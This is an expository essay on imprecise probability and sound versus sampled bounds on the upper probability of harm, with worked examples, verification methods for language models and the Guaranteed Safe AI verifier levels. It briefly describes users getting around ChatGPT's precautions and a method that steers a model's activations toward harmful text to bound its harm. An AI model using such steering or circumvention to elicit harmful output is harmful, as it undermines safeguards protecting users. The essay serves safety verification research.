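# Sampled estimates and sound bounds on the upper probability of harm

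## Upper probabilities of harm and what makes a bound sound

In the theory of imprecise probability, a credal set is a set of probability distributions that someone treats as possible descriptions of the world. People use credal sets when the evidence doesn't single out one distribution, for instance because records are short or experts disagree. An event such as an accident then has a range of probabilities across the set, and its upper probability is the supremum, or least upper bound, of that range.

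Researchers in AI safety use upper probabilities because they want to show, before an AI system acts, that the chance of harm stays under some limit whichever of the descriptions under consideration is true. That means finding the largest probability of harm over a set of descriptions that is often infinite, and in practice a computer usually searches only part of it. The largest value found in a partial search can be too low, which makes the system look safer than it is.

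In a small example, a warehouse stores a chemical that must stay cold. Harm occurs in a given year if the cooling fails and the alarm then fails. Three engineers have each fitted a model to patchy records from similar sites, and nobody can tell which model is right.

| Model | Cooling fails | Alarm fails, if cooling has failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
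| C | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The upper probability of harm is 0.08, and the lower probability, the smallest value that any of the three models gives, is 0.01. An analyst who weighted the models equally would report their average, 0.04. That average is within a safety limit of 0.05 but the upper probability exceeds it, which matters a good deal if model C is right.

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define the upper probability as a maximum over a compact set, roughly a set that contains its own limits. Without compactness there may be no maximum. For example, a family of distributions with harm probabilities 0.07, 0.079, 0.0799 and so on never reaches 0.08, but 0.08 is the least number that none of them exceeds. This least number is called the supremum, and it serves as the upper probability when there is no maximum. It follows from the definition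 that the upper probability of harm equals one minus the lower probability of no harm, here 1 − 0.92. Adding mixtures of A, B and C to the set would not raise the upper probability, because a mixture's harm probability is a weighted average of theirs. For this reason many algorithms check only extreme points, the members of a convex set that are not mixtures of other members.

### Inner estimates and outer bounds

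Suppose the analyst has time to examine only A and B. The largest harm probability found is 0.03, and C goes unnoticed.

The analyst can instead ignore which cooling figure belongs with which alarm figure, and use only the fact that in all three models the probability of cooling failure is at most 0.20 and the probability of alarm failure is at most 0.50. Many distributions that no engineer proposed also satisfy these limits. The largest harm probability among all distributions within the limits is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. This is a relaxation, an easier optimization problem that allows every solution of the original and possibly more.

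A short proof shows that 0.03 had to be too low, or at best exact, and that 0.10 had to be too high. In what follows, K is the credal set, H is the harm, and U(K) is the supremum of P(H) over all distributions P in K.

If D ⊆ K, every P in D also belongs to K, so P(H) ≤ U(K), and therefore U(D) ≤ U(K).

If K ⊆ E, every P in K also belongs to E, so P(H) ≤ U(E), and therefore U(K) ≤ U(E).

An inner estimate, such as 0.03, is a value obtained from some members of the credal set. An outer bound, such as 0.10, is a value proved to be at least the upper probability. A method is sound if the upper limit it reports is never below the true value, given its stated assumptions. The relaxation is sound in this sense, but the partial search is not.

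Three differences measure how far the inner estimate and the outer bound are from the upper probability and from each other. The shortfall is the upper probability minus the inner estimate, here 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. The slack is the outer bound minus the upper probability, here 0.02. The optimization gap is the outer bound minus the inner estimate, here 0.07, which equals the shortfall plus the slack. Outside a toy example, nobody knows the upper probability, so an analyst can compute only the gap. Neither the shortfall nor the slack can exceed the gap, but an analyst who sees a gap of 0.07 cannot tell whether the search was poor or the relaxation was crude.

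*Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) uses the gap in this way. It studies networks of linked variables whose probabilities lie in sets. The largest networks were too big for exact answers, so the experiment measured the distance between inner estimates from a local search and outer bounds from two algorithms.

The proof assumes that the analyst evaluates each distribution exactly. Simulation breaks that assumption. Model A gives harm a probability of 0.01, yet about one in four runs of 100 simulated years under A will contain two or more harmful years and so suggest 0.02 or higher. Taking the largest of many noisy figures makes such overshoots more likely. A simulated maximum can therefore land on either side of the upper probability, and it is neither a reliable inner estimate nor an outer bound. (How large the shortfall becomes when one samples from a set with many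 members is a separate matter of numbers.)

### What each value can decide

Suppose a regulator requires the upper probability of harm to be no more than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.12, the outer bound of 0.10 shows that the warehouse complies. If the threshold is 0.02, the inner estimate of 0.03 shows that it does not, because model B is in the set and exceeds the limit. If the threshold is 0.05, neither value determines whether the warehouse complies. The inner estimate is below the threshold, but this does not prove compliance because unexamined members of the set may be above it, as C is.

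A search that finds nothing above 0.05 does not show that the upper probability of harm is at most 0.05. Much testing of AI systems is a search of this kind. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, and that users found ways around its precautions within a day. Each fault the testers found was good evidence of a problem, but their failure to find others was very weak evidence that there were none.

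*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) turns the threshold argument into a working procedure for language models. It deals with a single distribution, the model's distribution over possible responses to a prompt, so it searches over responses rather than over a credal set. The logic is the same, because the total probability of the harmful responses found so far cannot exceed that of all harmful responses.

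A language model builds a response from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible responses form a tree, and multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that response. The program BEAVER keeps three running totals: the probability of responses that violate the safety property, the probability of those that satisfy it, and the probability of branches it has not yet resolved. If the totals are 0.04, 0.85 and 0.11, the probability of harm is at least 0.04 and at most 0.15, since in the worst case every unresolved branch violates the property. At each step, the program extends the most probable unresolved branch or, if the response is complete, checks it. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program.

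Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability of satisfying the property, so their upper and lower bounds are reversed relative to those used here. In terms of harm, a prompt is risky under their rule once the lower bound on harm exceeds the threshold, safe once the upper bound is at or below it, and open otherwise. With a threshold of 10%, the totals above leave the prompt open.

A prompt left "open" may well be risky, as one of their comparisons shows. It used the model Gemma-3-12B and 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic text. A baseline program that sampled whole responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones certified 52 prompts as risky and none as safe, leaving 248 open. BEAVER certified 281 as risky, with fewer runs of the model. Both programs are sound, so at least 229 of the baseline's 248 open prompts were risky, and treating "no violation proved" as a pass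 would have been wrong for more than nine in ten of them.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, built a method that computes only a lower bound on the probability of harm. It steers generation toward harmful continuations, using directions in the model's internal activations that correlate with harmful text, and then adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The steering is not guaranteed to work, but the bound holds either way. If the steering works poorly, the search finds less harmful text and the sum is smaller, but it still cannot exceed the true probability of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues observe that a bound of this kind can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. Because "sound" in the paper's title refers to a lower bound, a reader who wants an upper limit on harm should check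 whether a "sound bound" is an upper or a lower one before relying on it.

### Grades of assurance

Claimed upper limits also differ in how reliably they hold. The strongest kind always holds, given its assumptions, and does not depend on luck in sampling. The 0.10 for the warehouse and BEAVER's upper limit are both of this kind.

A weaker kind of bound holds with a stated probability. The standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which computes a lower and an upper limit on the probability of harm from the number of harmful outcomes in a sample of independent trials. At 99% confidence, the limits enclose the true probability in at least 99% of repetitions of the sampling. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.005^(1/n), which is about 0.0053 for 1,000 responses. Nazeri and colleagues computed the interval for one prompt at two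 values of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped as the harmful responses appeared.

This sort of confidence statement covers only the distribution that produced the sample. Simulating more years under model A brings the interval closer to 0.01 but does not change the probability of harm under C. A statistical guarantee for a whole credal set must also account for the distributions that nobody sampled. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek a probabilistic guarantee for the case where several theories of the world remain plausible.

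The two kinds can be used together. Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large collection of adversarial ones, certified each prompt with limits that always hold, and then applied Clopper–Pearson to the count of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy collection were risky for each of the five models tested. They counted open prompts as not risky, so 42% is still a valid lower limit. For an upper limit, they would have had to count the open prompts as risky.

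The weakest kind is an estimate that converges to the right answer as computation grows, with no statement about how close it is at any point. For example, a program could repeatedly pick one of the engineers' models at random and record the highest harm probability so far. It will eventually find C. If each model is equally likely to come up, five draws miss C with probability (2/3)^5, about 0.13, and a user who knows that figure has a stronger result, one that holds with a stated probability. If C instead comes up once in a million draws, the program still converges, by the same theorem, but the probability that it has missed C after 10,000 draws is 0.99. A user who knows only that the program converges cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

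Older classifications group guarantees differently. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists Boolean guarantees, which affirm a property or return a counterexample, along with approximate, "anytime approximate" and statistical ones. Its approximate class includes both over-approximations and under-approximations. These have opposite uses for a safety threshold, so the label "approximate guarantee" omits the direction of the approximation, which a decision-maker most needs to know. The anytime class provides both upper and lower bounds and tightens them over time, which is a fair description of BEAVER.

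### Guaranteed safe AI and its ranking of verifiers

All these grades appear in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that named a research agenda. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the formal definition, the world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action, and a footnote mentions credal sets. When the specification concerns the worst-case probability of harm, the verifier must therefore compute or bound an upper probability.

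Dalrymple and colleagues define a guarantee fairly broadly. It may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a "reliable and sound upper bound" on the probability of a violation. Where no proof is available, or where nobody can define the undesirable behavior formally, they also accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges asymptotically with computational resources. The definition therefore admits both a sound bound and an estimate that may, at any finite time, lie below the true value. The formal version allows a verifier that never finishes and keeps issuing better estimates. It requires the successive sets of values to nest, but this alone does not ensure that any of them contains the true value.

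Section 3.4 of the paper then ranks verifiers by the strength of what they deliver.

| Level | What the verifier delivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
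| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Coverage in the limit, combined with attacks that use internal states |
| 8 | Level 7 plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows converging estimates, which are at Levels 6 and 7. A system can therefore meet the definition without having what the paper calls a strong guarantee, so it is worth asking which level is meant when the term "guaranteed safe AI" appears elsewhere.

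Level 8 deserves some suspicion when the target is an upper probability. In a sum of probabilities, the amount left uncovered is enough to give a bound. BEAVER's unresolved branches carry a probability of 0.11, so they can add at most 0.11 to the probability of harm. Coverage alone doesn't bound an upper probability, because it is a maximum over the credal set. The analyst who has examined A and B has covered two thirds of the set, but the worst case is in the remaining third. An outer bound requires a further fact, such as a limit on how fast the harm probability can change between neighboring distributions.

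The definition requires the world model to over-approximate the relevant effects where feasible. This helps because enlarging a set never lowers its supremum, but it yields an outer bound only if the maximization over the enlarged set is sound. If the verifier searches only part of that set, its result may be above or below the true upper probability. In the warehouse example, the true upper probability is 0.08. A search of the relaxed set might stop at cooling failure 0.10 and alarm failure 0.10, giving 0.01, or it might reach the corner and give 0.10.

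Level 10 differs from Level 9 in who can check the result. A certificate is data that lets a third party check a bound without repeating the search. For the warehouse, the certificate would be the two caps, 0.20 and 0.50, with evidence that every model respects them, and the checker would do one multiplication of the caps. Dalrymple and colleagues add that Level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code.

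### Soundness and the choice of set

A bound can be sound even if the warehouse is more dangerous than the bound allows. Suppose a fourth engineer arrives with better records and a model in which cooling fails with probability 0.25 and the alarm then fails with probability 0.60, so that harm has probability 0.15. The proof that the upper probability is at most 0.10 is still correct for the original three models, but none of them described the warehouse accurately.

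Enlarging the set is the obvious remedy, but each added distribution can raise the upper probability but never lower it. If the set contains every distribution, the upper probability of harm is 1 and no system passes.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) treats the two sources of doubt separately. It studies a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, for an agent whose sensors make errors, and it uses a set of admissible models of those errors. If the set contains the true error model, the agent stays safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H, where βγ is the guaranteed probability of staying safe for one step. A separate number, λ, bounds the probability that the set contains the true error model. Even when it does, the guarantee weakens quickly as H grows. With βγ at 0.99, it falls to about 0.37 over 100 steps.

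Critics of the guaranteed safe agenda go further and doubt that anyone can model the open world well enough for such guarantees to mean much. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both replies seem right, though making an assumption explicit does not make it true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker, because an AI's ability to predict the world well enough to act in it does not mean that people can write down a set of models that they have good reason to think contains the truth.

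The definition of harm is another assumption. Wadhwa and colleagues counted a response as toxic when an automatic classifier scored it, or any opening part of it, at 0.5 or more. Their bounds apply to toxicity as measured by that classifier, at one temperature and up to a maximum response length.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds work on this agenda, has since moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann attributed the move to faster AI progress and wrote that international agreement on verified gatekeepers for powerful AI had become less likely. The program still wants to handle specifications that set upper bounds on the probability of a harmful outcome, and it aims to extend its methods to imprecise probabilistic models. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will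 depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the program funds tools to help people audit both.

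## Random sampling from a simple credal set

The warehouse example had only three models, so the analyst could check them all. Most credal sets have infinitely many members, so no search can examine every one. A natural alternative is to draw members at random and keep the largest probability of harm. How far that value falls below the true maximum depends on how much of the set has a probability of harm near the maximum. Even with a modest number of dimensions, this can be almost none of the set.

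Take a system that can end in any of 20 outcomes, one of which is harm. Its engineers have a reference distribution that gives harm a probability of 0.001, but they only trust it up to a point. They think the true distribution is a mixture of 90% of the reference distribution and 10% of some other distribution, about which they know nothing. The credal set K contains every such mixture. If q is the probability that the unknown part gives to harm, then

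P(H) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × q = 0.0009 + 0.1q.

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the upper probability of harm is 0.1009. We can find this value with one line of algebra, so the example is a convenient test for methods that don't use the algebra.

### What uniform draws find

To sample from K, the analyst needs a rule for drawing the unknown part. A common choice is the uniform distribution over the simplex, the set of all lists of 20 nonnegative numbers that sum to one. The lists with q ≥ x form a copy of the simplex scaled by a factor of 1 − x. The simplex has 19 dimensions, because any 19 of the numbers determine the last one, so the smaller copy has (1 − x)^19 of the volume, which is the probability that a single draw gives q ≥ x.

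All of n independent draws fall below x with probability [1 − (1 − x)^19]^n. Setting this to one half and solving for x gives the median of the largest q:

x = 1 − (1 − 2^(−1/n))^(1/19) ≈ 1 − (0.693/n)^(1/19).

For 1,000 draws, x is 0.318 and the median largest probability of harm is about 0.033. For a million draws, x is 0.526 and the median is about 0.053, so a thousand times as many draws cuts the shortfall only from 0.068 to 0.047. A draw has q of at least 0.95 with probability 0.05^19, or about 1.9 × 10^−25, so an analyst would need about 5 × 10^24 draws on average to see one. At a billion draws per second, that would take more than 160 million years.

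Suppose the safety limit is 0.05, about half the true value. A draw violates it only if q is above 0.491, which happens less than three times in a million. A test with 1,000 draws would therefore find no violation 99.7% of the time.

The same calculation with fewer outcomes shows how quickly sampling deteriorates. In every row below, the upper probability is 0.1009.

| Number of outcomes | Median largest value, 1,000 draws | Median largest value, 1,000,000 draws | Expected draws until q ≥ 0.95 |
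|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 400 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.098 | 160,000 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.080 | 5 × 10^11 |
| 20 | 0.033 | 0.053 | 5 × 10^24 |

Polyak and Shcherbakov (2016), in *Why does Monte Carlo Fail to Work Properly in High-Dimensional Optimization Problems?*, proved similar results for balls and boxes. They chose linear functions, the easiest to maximize, to see whether random search could handle even those. Their closest case to the simplex is the set of points whose coordinates, ignoring signs, sum to at most one. Getting within 5% of the maximum of the first coordinate on this set with 95% probability takes 119 samples in one dimension, about 48,000 in three and 6 × 10^13 in ten.

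High dimension doesn't always require many samples. If the set is a box and the function depends on a single coordinate, 59 samples give 10% accuracy with the same probability, however many dimensions the box has. If the function is instead the sum of ten coordinates, it takes about 10^10 samples, because all ten coordinates must be large at once. The simplex behaves more like the sum, even though P(H) depends only on q, because a large q leaves little probability for the other 19 outcomes combined.

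Regular grids do no better than random sampling. For the ten-coordinate sum, Polyak and Shcherbakov calculated that a uniform grid needs 6 × 10^12 points for 10% accuracy, while random sampling needs 1.7 × 10^10 to reach that accuracy with probability 99%. They also tried Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly than random sampling does. In 20 dimensions, where the true maximum was 20, the largest value found with a million points was 6.7 for the grid, 10.9 for the Sobol sequence and 11.9 for random sampling.

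A hill-climbing search would solve the 20-outcome example easily, because a linear function has no local optimum worse than the global one. Polyak and Shcherbakov give a slightly nonlinear function that it would not solve easily. In 15 dimensions, a local search reaches the true optimum only from a region that fills about 10^−15 of the ball, and from every other starting point it reaches an optimum half as good.

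### Checking the extreme points

The extreme points of K are the 20 mixtures whose unknown part puts all its probability on one outcome. Nineteen of them give harm a probability of 0.0009 and the other gives 0.1009. Evaluating all 20 therefore gives the exact upper probability of harm, 0.1009, which 10^24 random draws would probably only approach.

This is the rule about mixtures from the warehouse example. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) derives it from the fact that the probability of an event is linear in the distribution. The rule also explains why most random draws, which are mixtures of the extreme points, land near 0.006.

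A quantity can easily fail to be linear in the probabilities, and its maximum may then lie away from the extreme points. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) studies the value of perfect information, which is how much a decision-maker would gain on average by learning the truth before choosing. In a worked example, the largest value among the models that generate the set was £349, but the maximum over the whole set was £514, at a mixture of them. This happens because the value is the minimum of several linear functions, one for each available action, and such a minimum can peak in the interior. The same could happen to a probability of harm if the operator may pick the safest action for each distribution. Checking the extreme points would then give only an inner estimate. Iskandar used a linear program, which finds the interior maximum exactly.

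The other obstacle is number, since some credal sets, such as those of large credal networks, have far too many extreme points to list.

### A guarantee about share

Engineers who sample uncertain systems often cite a theorem that seems to promise more than the figures above allow. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, treated the uncertain parameters of a control system as random variables with a given density, and derived explicit sample sizes. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, restate the result for worst-case performance. Draw n independent samples and record the largest value. If

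n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the values above the recorded one have a total share of at most ε under the sampling measure.

The proof uses the slice of the set that holds the highest values and has a share ε. More than a share ε of the set can have values above the recorded maximum only if all n draws miss this slice, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. Requiring this probability to be at most δ gives the formula. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) shows that the sample size is both necessary and sufficient, and credits the sufficiency result to Khargonekar and Tikku as well as to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene.

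With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 459 draws, regardless of the number of outcomes. In the 20-outcome example, the median largest value after 459 draws is 0.030. Only about 0.15% of the sampling measure lies above 0.030, so the theorem holds, but the values in that 0.15% extend up to 0.1009. Even a recorded maximum of 0.0224 would have satisfied the guarantee, because 1% of the measure lies above it. The theorem limits how much of the measure lies above the recorded value, but not how high those values go, so it gives no outer bound on the upper probability.

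K is a set of distributions and has no measure of its own, so the analyst has to choose one. The analyst could equally well draw q uniformly between 0 and 1 and then divide the remainder among the other 19 outcomes at random. This rule also gives every region of the set some chance, and the theorem still applies, but the median largest value after 1,000 draws is now 0.1008. Nothing the engineers know favors either rule. If they had a measure they believed in, they could average over it and would not need a credal set.

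Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, studied this problem for control systems with parameters in a box. They observed that the estimated probability of good performance depends on the distribution chosen, asked which choice is "reasonable", and defined two worst-case criteria to justify the uniform distribution. They were asking about the probability of reaching a performance level, not the size of a maximum. In the 20-outcome example, uniform sampling gives 0.033 for the maximum.

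The wording of software can hide all this. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes a control toolbox whose "worst-case performance estimation" reports the worst case among the sampled ones and sets the number of samples by the formula above. A sample command uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6, for which 132 samples suffice. One chance in a million of failure sounds very safe, but the guarantee allows a tenth of the sampling measure to perform worse than the reported worst case. (Fitting an extreme value distribution to sampled maxima, as one robustness score for neural networks does, extrapolates beyond the sample but still doesn't prove a bound.)

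### Adding noise

So far we have assumed that the analyst can compute the exact probability of harm under each drawn distribution. Often the analyst can only estimate it by simulation. Two-level Monte Carlo draws distributions from the credal set, estimates the probability of harm under each from sampled outcomes, and reports the largest estimate.

Suppose the analyst draws 1,000 distributions uniformly, as before. With 10 simulated outcomes for each, there is about a 90% chance that at least one distribution will show two or more harms, so the reported maximum is usually 0.2, roughly double the true upper probability. Increasing the outcomes to 100 each lowers the typical reported maximum to 0.06, and increasing them to 10,000 each lowers it to about 0.033, well below the true value.

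Troffaes, in *Imprecise Monte Carlo Simulation and Iterative Importance Sampling*, proved a theorem that separates the two effects. He stated it for minima; what follows is the version for maxima. Let θ(t) be the true probability of harm under member t of the set, and let θ̂(X, t) be an unbiased estimate of it from random data X. Let τ(X) be the member with the largest estimate, and let X′ be fresh data, independent of X. Then

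E[θ̂(X′, τ(X))] ≤ max θ(t) ≤ E[max θ̂(X, t)],

where E denotes the average over repetitions.

The right-hand inequality holds because the largest estimate is never below the estimate for the member with the highest true probability of harm, which averages to the true maximum. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates therefore biases the result upward. The left-hand inequality holds because, once the search has picked a member, an estimate from fresh data averages to that member's true probability, which cannot exceed the maximum. Re-evaluating the chosen member on fresh data therefore biases the result downward. Troffaes remarks that earlier work on imprecise probability did not normally mention that the usual estimator is biased.

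The theorem assumes a maximization over the entire set K, but two-level Monte Carlo maximizes only over the sampled subset D. The right-hand inequality therefore applies to U(D), so the largest estimate is on average at least U(D). Since U(D) is itself at most U(K), this doesn't establish whether the reported value is above or below U(K). Noise raises the reported value and the incomplete search lowers it, by amounts that depend on the number of distributions, the number of outcomes and the shape of the set. Troffaes rightly warns that two-level Monte Carlo generally gives only a "non-conservative solution", but the reported value is not always too low, as the run with 10 outcomes shows.

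The left-hand inequality still holds, because the fresh estimate averages to at most U(D), which is at most U(K). In the run with 10 outcomes each, the distribution that the search picks has, on average, a true probability of harm of about 0.013, so the reported 0.2 was almost all due to chance. An analyst who simulates the chosen distribution afresh and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit gets a lower limit on the upper probability that is valid at the stated confidence. No similar fix gives a valid upper limit unless the maximization covers the whole set.

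When it does cover the whole set, Troffaes combines the two estimators into a confidence interval. The analyst repeats the calculation many times, averages each estimator and adds a margin for sampling error at both ends. Troffaes tried this on a problem with five categories and a true minimum of −0.6. He computed six intervals, using between 4 and 128 samples and the same number of repetitions. Three of them lay entirely above the true value. For an upper probability, the equivalent error is an upper limit below the true value. Troffaes suspects that the errors were partly caused by a bias in the estimator at small sample sizes, which the interval did not allow for.

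### When the estimates converge

An estimator is consistent if the probability of an error larger than any fixed amount goes to zero as the sample grows. Troffaes proved that the maximum of noisy estimates is consistent when the set is finite and the estimate for each member is consistent. For infinite sets, he showed that the maximum is consistent if the functions being averaged form a Glivenko–Cantelli class, which means that the largest error across the whole set shrinks to zero on average.

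Whether this happens depends heavily on how the analyst generates the data. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*, Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock consider a set whose members all have the same expectation. If each member is simulated independently, any added member may by chance give a higher estimate than the rest, so searching more members can only increase the upward bias. Troffaes reaches the same conclusion by a different argument and advises fixing the random seed so that all members use the same random numbers. Their errors then tend to rise and fall together, which makes comparisons between members more reliable.

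In importance sampling, the analyst draws one sample from a single distribution and reweights it for every other member of the set, multiplying each outcome by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Decadt and colleagues show that for estimators built on one shared sample, the bias never increases as the sample grows. They also give conditions for consistency that are easier to check than Troffaes's. The estimator is consistent if each member is described by finitely many parameters within fixed bounds and if, for each outcome, the reweighted quantity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in those parameters. The multiple can differ between outcomes, but its average must be finite. They use conditions of this kind to prove consistency when estimating the upper failure probability of a beam resting on a spring.

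They also built a case where consistency fails. It uses infinitely many densities on an interval, chosen so that for any finite sample, some density is zero at every sampled point. The averaged quantity always exceeds 1, yet the estimate of its lower expectation is 0 at every sample size. The estimator is consistent for any finite selection of these densities, so testing a few of them would not have revealed the problem.

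A consistent estimator can still be far off in a single run, as the 20-outcome example also shows. If we draw 1,000 outcomes from the reference distribution and reweight them for every member of K, the largest estimate is 0.1009 times the number of harms in the sample, because the member with q = 1 gives harm 100.9 times its reference probability. This estimator is unbiased and consistent, and it searches all of K. But about 37% of such samples contain no harm, so the reported upper probability is zero. Another 37% contain exactly one harm and give the right answer, and the rest give at least double the right answer.

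Troffaes reduces this noise by repeatedly finding the member of the set that appears worst, drawing a new sample from it and searching again. In his five-category problem, the first sample of 128 was equivalent to only about two independent draws at the optimum, but by the third round the new sample was equivalent to all 128. This improves the estimate a great deal but does not make it a sound bound.

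### From samples to an outer bound

Two further facts about the credal set can turn a finite list of exact evaluations into a sound upper limit. One is a Lipschitz constant L, a proved limit on how fast the probability of harm changes with distance between distributions. The other is a complete covering, a proof that every member of K lies within some distance r of a distribution on the list. If M is the largest value on the list, then

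U(K) ≤ M + L × r.

Any P in K has a nearest listed distribution P′. P′(H) is at most M, and P(H) exceeds P′(H) by at most L × r, so P(H) is at most M + L × r. If the listed distributions all belong to K, M is also an inner estimate, and the optimization gap is L × r.

Total variation is a convenient distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Iskandar proves that the expectation of a quantity changes by at most its range (highest value minus lowest) times the total variation distance. Harm is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so its range is 1 and L = 1.

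In the 20-outcome example, a list with one entry is enough for a useful bound. Every member of K shares 90% of its probability with the reference distribution, so it lies within 0.1 of it. The reference distribution gives harm a probability of 0.001, so U(K) ≤ 0.001 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.101. The slack is 0.0001, a better result than a million random draws gave, and obtaining it took one evaluation and a fact about the whole set.

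This method works well in the example because some member of the set puts the entire 0.1 on harm. If the engineers also learned that the unknown part gives harm a probability of at most 0.3, the upper probability would drop to 0.0309, but the bound from the single entry would still be 0.101. To tighten the bound in general, the analyst must cover the set with smaller balls, and the number of balls needed grows very quickly with dimension.

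Troffaes (2012), in *Finite Approximations to Coherent Choice*, calculated how many distributions are enough. He measured error as the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance. The unknown part makes up a tenth of the mixture, so to guarantee a gap of at most 0.01 in P(H), the analyst needs to cover the unknown parts to within 0.2 on this scale.

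| Number of outcomes | Error 0.2 | Error 0.1 | Error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^3.3 | 10^4.1 | 10^5.0 |
| 12 | 10^12.5 | 10^15.5 | 10^18.7 |
| 20 | 10^21.8 | 10^27.1 | 10^32.6 |

These are upper bounds on the number required, and Troffaes stresses that only extreme cases attain them. Comparing volumes gives a lower bound. With 20 outcomes, a ball of total variation radius 0.1 fills at most about 3.5 billionths of the simplex, so covering the simplex takes at least roughly 280 million such balls. Decadt and colleagues use a general bound on the number of balls that is proportional to (1/r)^m, where r is the radius and m is the dimension of the set. Halving the radius in 19 dimensions multiplies that bound by about 524,000.

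An analyst can treat random draws, however many, as a covering only after proving that they leave no gap wider than r. The Lipschitz constant also needs a proof. An estimate based on the steepest slope in a sample can be too low, because it is also a sampled maximum.

Troffaes calls the numbers "quite depressing" but points out that many problems have structure that reduces them. This problem does, because P(H) depends on the unknown part only through q, so it is enough to cover the range of q. With the engineers' new limit, q lies between 0 and 0.3, and two distributions, with q at 0.1 and 0.2, cover that range with a radius of 0.1. The larger of their harm probabilities is 0.0209. P(H) changes by 0.1 for each unit of q, so adding 0.1 × 0.1 gives an outer bound of 0.0309, which equals the upper probability.

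## Worst-case distributions under a limit on the mean

The engineers in the 20-outcome example had a reference distribution. Often people know only a range and an average. Suppose a system causes a loss X between 0 and 1, where 1 means losing everything at stake, and good records show that the mean of X is at most 0.01. Harm means a loss of 0.5 or more. The credal set K contains every distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose mean is at most 0.01. No finite list of numbers describes every member of K, so it isn't clear how an analyst would draw one at random.

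The upper probability of harm is nevertheless easy to find. A harmful outcome adds least to the mean if X is exactly 0.5, and a harmless one adds least if X is 0. If X is 0.5 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.5p, so the limit on the mean allows p to be at most 0.02. The worst-case distribution therefore gives a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.02 and no loss otherwise.

*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2010) compares the same problem to placing a pound of play dough on a seesaw that balances at the mean m. The goal is to put as much dough as possible at or beyond a point a without tipping the seesaw. The best way is to put some exactly at a and the rest at the far left end, which places a share m/a at a. This share is the bound from Markov's inequality, and here it equals 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

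### A proof from a straight line

The two-point distribution belongs to K, so it proves that the upper probability is at least 0.02. Showing that no other member of K does worse takes a separate argument. Let the harm indicator be 1 when x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It is at most 2x for every x between 0 and 1, because 2x is never negative and is at least 1 once x reaches 0.5. For any distribution in K, taking expectations of both sides gives

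P(X ≥ 0.5) ≤ E[2X] = 2E[X] ≤ 0.02.

This covers all the members of K at once, without examining any of them.

The line 2x solves a second optimization problem, called the dual of the original. The analyst chooses two numbers, a and b, with b ≥ 0, so that a + bx is at least the harm indicator for every x between 0 and 1. The same argument then gives P(X ≥ 0.5) ≤ a + 0.01b. The dual problem is to make this bound as small as possible.

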